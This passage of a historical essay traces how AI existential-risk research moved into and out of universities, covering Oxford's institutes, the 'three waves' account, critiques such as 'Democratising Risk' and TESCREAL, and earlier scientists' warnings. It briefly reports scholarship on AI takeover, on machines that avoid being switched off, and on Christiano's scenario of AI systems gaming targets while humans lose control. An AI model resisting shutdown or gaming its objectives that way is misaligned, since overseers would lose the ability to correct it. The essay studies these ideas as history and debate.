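Oxford's philosophers tolerated work on AI risk at GPI, which suggests that they had not rejected the subject itself. GPI's earlier work arguably left AI mostly out, but its final list of publications has a section on risks from AI. In 2024, the year FHI closed, *The Philosophical Quarterly* published a paper by GPI's Adam Bales on AI takeover. *Philosophical Studies* published one by Elliott Thornley on how to design a useful machine that will let people switch it off, a problem that Stuart Armstrong had worked on at FHI in 2010. The same journal also published Thorstad's case against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Philosophers could now argue either side of the old mailing-list questions in their own journals.

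Oxford also stayed in the area after closing FHI. Within four months it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about a future in which AI helps people to flourish. Ord went to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which had funded FHI's first years. Together with CSER's survival at Cambridge, this is fairly good evidence that the universities had turned against a way of organising research rather than against research on AI's dangers.

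But the new arrangements don't preserve everything. Ough notes that the lab has all new staff and pays much more respect to classical philosophy than FHI did. "Flourishing" also covers much besides extinction. Neither the lab nor CSER seems well suited to the posthuman hopes in Bostrom's 2002 paper. The parts of his framing that suited a discipline or a government department could survive without FHI, but the transhumanist part had depended much more on an institute where nobody had to fit in.

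Several researchers in the field have left universities. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, an independent institute in Stockholm, and was finishing a very long book on the physical limits of what advanced civilisations could achieve. Bostrom told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia". A few weeks before FHI closed, he published *Deep Utopia*, about life after superintelligence has gone well.

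## What historians and critics argue

Most people who have written the history of existential risk research have a stake in the field. SJ Beard works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Émile Torres, the former longtermist who found Bostrom's 1996 email, is one of the movement's best-known critics. Their joint history, which covers the field up to 2020, is much more favorable to it than Torres's later work.

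### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field into three waves, which differ in how researchers defined existential risk, what they valued, how they classified dangers and what methods they used.

| | First wave, from 2002 | Second wave, after 2009 | Third wave, from about 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Loss of intelligent life or its potential | Loss of much of the future's expected value | Often just "extinction", "collapse" or a global catastrophe |
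| Values | Transhumanism and total utilitarianism | Longtermism | Several, including concern for people alive now |
| Classification | By outcome, from bangs to whimpers | By a problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability | By fragile systems, how harm spreads and why prevention fails |
| Methods | Causal chains, and reasoning from our place in history | Expected value, subjective probabilities and expert surveys | Systems thinking, disaster studies and public policy |

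Total utilitarianism is the view that people should create as much wellbeing as possible, including by creating more happy people. Few people hold that view or hope to become posthuman, and Beard and Torres think this limited whom the first wave could work with.

The field's methods also put outsiders off. One was the "doomsday argument", which treats each of us as a random sample of all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that about 100 billion people have lived so far. A random human would be 500 times more likely to be among the first 100 billion if the final total were 200 billion than if it were 100 trillion. On this reasoning, early extinction is more probable than it seemed. Many researchers in the field took such arguments seriously, but most people outside it were sceptical.

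In the second wave of existential risk research, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord redefined an existential catastrophe as an event that makes a good future much less likely, even if humanity later recovers. A global dictatorship that eventually fell could count under their definition, but might not under Bostrom's, which required permanent damage.

Third-wave researchers made a bigger change by asking why a society would fail to withstand a shock. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for single events that could kill everyone. The third wave borrowed three terms from disaster studies. If a huge volcano erupts, the eruption is the hazard, farming that can't cope is the vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight that connects them is the exposure. On this view, a small hazard could destroy a fragile civilisation.

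Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher, argued that the field preferred "sexy" risks such as AI, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline. She wanted more work on slow, messy problems such as soil loss. She also thought catastrophes were bad because they harm living people, not because a vast future would be lost.

The waves describe ideas better than they describe people. Beard and Torres say that researchers moved between waves and that the older approaches never went away. Bostrom, the central figure of the first wave, reappears in the third with a classification of civilisation's vulnerabilities. Beard and Torres also place their own circle in this most recent wave, including Torres, for work on the kinds of people who might destroy the world if they could, and several of Beard's Cambridge colleagues.

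The sequence also fits AI less well than it fits the wider field. Hibbard was asking about owners, profits and governments in 2003, when the first wave had barely begun. After 2020, funders and officials focused heavily on AI, the kind of risk Kuhlemann thought researchers already favoured.

### From speculation to discipline

Burden and colleagues describe the field as maturing in three stages. Until around 2000 people speculated about the risk, then Yudkowsky and Bostrom analysed AI systems as rational agents, and after 2014 researchers ran experiments and questioned the old assumptions. Beard and Martin Rees helped to edit the book that included this chapter, so it too is a history written by insiders.

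Their best evidence is how researchers have criticised two premises of *Superintelligence*: that AI will suddenly become far more capable, and that almost any goal would make such an AI dangerous.

Paul Christiano disputed the claim that AI capabilities would leap suddenly, arguing that slightly worse versions usually come before a powerful technology. The research group AI Impacts looked for historical exceptions and found few. Ben Garfinkel argued that even if most possible goals are dangerous, that doesn't show designers will choose a dangerous one. He compared the choice to designing an aeroplane, where most possible combinations of open and closed windows leave at least one open, but engineers build planes with all of them closed.

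Burden and colleagues conclude that the case for existential risk still holds, because a catastrophe doesn't require a leap in AI capability. In one of Christiano's scenarios, people gradually hand police work, companies and factories to AI systems trained to meet targets such as "reduce reported crimes". The systems get better at meeting these targets without necessarily preventing crime, and people slowly lose control.

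A conclusion that survives the loss of a main premise may be robust, or its supporters may be finding new reasons for something they already believed. The history alone doesn't show which is true, though it is a good sign that much of the criticism came from people who took the danger seriously.

Burden and colleagues present the scrutiny of sudden progress as recent, but Goertzel expected slower growth in 2000, and Hanson argued against the idea of a sudden leap in 2006 and 2008. They also attribute the rise of AI governance partly to a growing recognition that technical errors aren't the only danger, a point Hibbard had made on SL4 in 2003. Some of the discipline's apparent maturing was academics taking up arguments that list members had already rejected.

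Burden and colleagues also say little about who funded the research, or about critics who thought it was the wrong research to do. They borrow the phrase "stochastic parrots" (language models that only imitate text) from a paper co-written by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, but don't discuss her objections to the field.

Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they have different views of history, not because some know more about computers. They trace one of these views, that technology accelerates towards a radical break, back through Vinge to the historian Henry Adams. In the early 1900s Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

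On this reading, researchers can improve their experiments without examining their assumptions about the direction of history. But Adams's mistake about coal is only a reason to extrapolate carefully, since an inherited assumption can still be right.

Fisher and Severini also point out that Vinge, in his 1993 essay, named competition as one of the forces that would produce superintelligence, because people would do anything to build it first. So one of the lists' founding texts already described the rivalry that Yudkowsky later treated as secondary.

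### Who gets to define the catastrophe?

Carla Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, of the Cambridge centre, published "Democratising Risk" in December 2021. They argued that the field's most influential work relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combined transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. They objected mainly that few people hold these views, rather than that the views are false. If the definition of existential risk includes a particular idea of humanity's potential, a small, unrepresentative group has decided for everyone else what counts as a catastrophe.

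In their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that researchers should study extinction separately from the question of why it would be bad, use a wider range of methods, and let the public help decide which risks are acceptable. They also worried that people who believe they are protecting a vast future could justify dangerous measures, such as very intrusive surveillance.

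A vote can't determine whether a machine would resist being switched off, but that doesn't settle who may take the risk. If experts agreed that a project had a 1% chance of killing everyone, they would still have no special authority to decide that its benefits were worth it. Hibbard made a cruder version of this point to Yudkowsky in 2003.

Another reply is that people can fear extinction without accepting any of the three philosophies. In 2014, for example, British officials published a chapter on existential risk that didn't mention posthumans. The criticism therefore applies better to Bostrom's early papers than to most of what governments later adopted.

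When Cremer and Kemp released the paper, they wrote that they had lost collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it, partly because some feared that they or their institutions would lose funding. Beard and Torres also suggest that researchers may have held back criticism for fear of losing resources. But the pressure can't have been the same everywhere, since GPI published Thorstad's objections.

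### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres made a much more hostile case in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They criticized a group of ideologies they call "TESCREAL", which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread through space and re-engineer the universe, and "rationalism" here means the community around Yudkowsky's blogs. Their criticism extends beyond risk research to people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as quickly as possible.

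In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises the argument's three main premises: these movements share people and ideas, they descend from eugenics, and their beliefs now shape AI in harmful ways. The supporting evidence comes from the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space, because figures such as Bostrom belonged to so many of the movements it covers. Bostrom, a transhumanist and Extropian, also helped to found longtermism.

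The mailing-list archives strongly support this premise for the founders, but it is weaker for those who came later. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them, although an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. The TESCREAL label also groups Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths.

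Brennan concedes that Goertzel and Yudkowsky share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. A medieval peasant would likewise find Republicans and Democrats similar, because both believe in elections. The acronym TESCREAL is useful for describing what the two men have in common. But they disagreed about how fast AI would improve and how dangerous it would be, so the fact that both belong to the TESCREAL bundle can't explain why Yudkowsky's view won more support.

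**Descent from eugenics.** Early eugenicists tried to change populations by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave, including transhumanism, that hopes to improve individuals through technology. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also cite discriminatory statements by prominent figures, including Bostrom's email, and a preoccupation with IQ.

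The link to Huxley is real, but Globaia, an educational organisation that has published a digest of the paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the organised movement to the late 1980s. The shared name doesn't show how much the Extropians took from Huxley 30 years later. James Hughes, who spoke at FHI's 2008 conference, and Eli Sennesh also replied that this genealogy neglects futurism's left-wing tradition.

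Even a direct line of descent wouldn't settle whether the ideas are true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics while promoting eugenics, and statisticians still use correlation. Origins are better evidence of what a group is likely to overlook, so critics have a reason to check whether researchers who worry about humanity as a whole neglect harms to particular groups.

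The AI argument most plausibly inherited the habit of ranking all minds on a single scale of intelligence. Bostrom largely avoids this habit in his later work by defining intelligence as something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A machine could have enough of that skill to avoid being switched off whether or not IQ tests measure anything important in people.

### Effects on AI today

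The claim about present effects matters most for policy. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody has specified what it is for. They say companies nevertheless build such systems, using enormous resources and exploiting workers, and then present themselves as protecting humanity from a future machine. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, describes this as using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

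The testing argument is the strongest part of Gebru and Torres's paper, and it doesn't depend on eugenics. They recommend well-defined systems with limited purposes. Eric Drexler made a similar proposal for separate AI services in 2019, while at FHI. Burden and colleagues doubt that companies would build only limited systems, because a general agent would probably be more competitive.

There is also good evidence that the lists encouraged people to build AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Gebru's memories fit this. She first heard the argument for making AI risk the top priority more than ten years before the Truthdig event, when its supporters were on the fringe and she could avoid them. By 2023, she said, they were "at the forefront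 of all of the funding". This doesn't show that the lists alone drove the race to build AI, since companies also had commercial reasons to want a machine that could do most jobs.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked for effects on research by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, or from roughly 35 to 1,300 a year, and overtook ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

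This result is partly due to the definitions. Silva and Oduro gave each paper a single main category and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, "such as discrimination". A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore usually count as ethics, even if it was also relevant to safety. They acknowledge that the definitions are their main design decision. The models also read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any discussion of race that appeared only in the body of a paper.

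Their evidence about companies doesn't have this problem. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that define which harms would require them to act. These frameworks mostly set limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set none for racial discrimination, though Silva and Oduro found exceptions at NVIDIA and Cohere.

That does not prove that work on extinction took resources from work on discrimination, a claim Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument". The conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of safety papers could grow quickly without the number of ethics papers falling. A convincing test would track whether particular grants, jobs or officials' time moved from one subject to the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that sceptics have mostly made their case in interviews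 and other popular media, which may be why few academics have tested it carefully.

Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. Someone who believes AI may kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it without any special philosophy. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Longtermism matters more when the probability is tiny, or when people are deciding how long to delay a useful technology.

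The reply also explains how people with no history on the lists could come to share the concern. In May 2023 Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. Gebru responded that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, according to People of Color in Tech (2023). The citation is evidence that Bengio knew Bostrom's ideas. But if citing Bostrom makes someone a member, no outsider could agree with him, and the theory that only members hold these views cannot be tested.

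The two sides are closer on policy than on history. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to MIRI's current position.

### Scientists outside the lists

Scientists had been warning about human extinction for decades before the Extropians began to email one another. In the Franck report of June 1945, researchers on the American atomic bomb project predicted a nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan. Ten years later Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might "put an end to the human race".

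Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, describe what these scientists did next. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met and helped make arms treaties possible. Other scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose Doomsday Clock was meant to get the public to pressure politicians. Russell also organised civil disobedience.

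Their framing overlaps with Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's less than the shared subject suggests.

| Choice | Concerned scientists | Yudkowsky and Bostrom, by 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death, suffering and the end of civilisation | Extinction, and for Bostrom also never becoming posthuman |
| Cause | Rival states, accidents and unrestrained research | For AI, mainly a mistake in a machine's goals |
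| Who prevents it | Governments, international bodies and the public | For AI, mainly its designers |
| Evidence | Existing weapons and models of their effects | Mostly argument about machines that didn't exist |

Some ideas that now seem typical of longtermism also appeared outside the mailing lists. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. Scientists also issued warnings before their evidence was complete. In 1983 Sagan warned in a Sunday magazine about "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the sun, before his team's study had appeared in *Science*. Critics at the time already thought the model was primitive. But other researchers could replace its figures for smoke and sunlight with better ones, whereas Yudkowsky and Hanson had no comparable way to measure how fast an AI would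 improve itself.

The idea of a machine with the wrong goal is also older than the mailing lists. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The lists were new in combining that mistake with a very rapid takeoff, so that a few designers would have only one chance to get it right. Treating a permanent failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe was also distinctive.

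Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up research into the most dangerous technologies. Bostrom held almost the opposite view, that giving it up permanently would itself be a disaster. But Joy had some connection to the transhumanists, since he dated his unease to a 1998 meeting with Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity.

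Rees was more independent. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving to 2100, but put Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". He compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven.

### Would universities have got there anyway?

The best reason to think academia would have taken up AI existential risk without the mailing lists is that academics had the basic argument before the lists existed. But the slow response to that argument is a reason for doubt. Wiener and Good published in the 1960s, and no university founded an institute to study the problem for 40 years. The panel of AI researchers that met in 2009 was still mostly sceptical.

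Rees would probably have supported a centre for catastrophic risks even without the mailing lists. It might have looked much like today's Cambridge centre, which covers biology and climate alongside AI. But Tallinn, who co-founded that centre, had come to the subject through the Singularity Institute.

Stuart Russell's account is the best evidence that concern about AI risk also reached academia independently of the mailing lists. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls that the first edition of his textbook, in the mid-1990s, already included the question of what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. He says he began warning about the risk publicly in a 2013 talk in London, where he suggested that superintelligent AI might be the biggest event in humanity's future.

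Even this route had some connection to the mailing lists. The textbook's third edition, published around the end of 2009, discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Russell might have reached the same conclusion without reading the chapter, as Wiener had, but one can't infer from his case what would have happened if nobody had written it.

Even without the mailing lists, universities would very probably have taken up catastrophic risk from AI at some point after deep learning took off in 2012. Hinton, for example, changed his mind because of what the machines could do. Scientists following the nuclear example would probably have talked more about arms races, misuse and treaties, and much less about posthumans. They might also have started several years later, which could have mattered a great deal in 2023, when ministers suddenly wanted advice.
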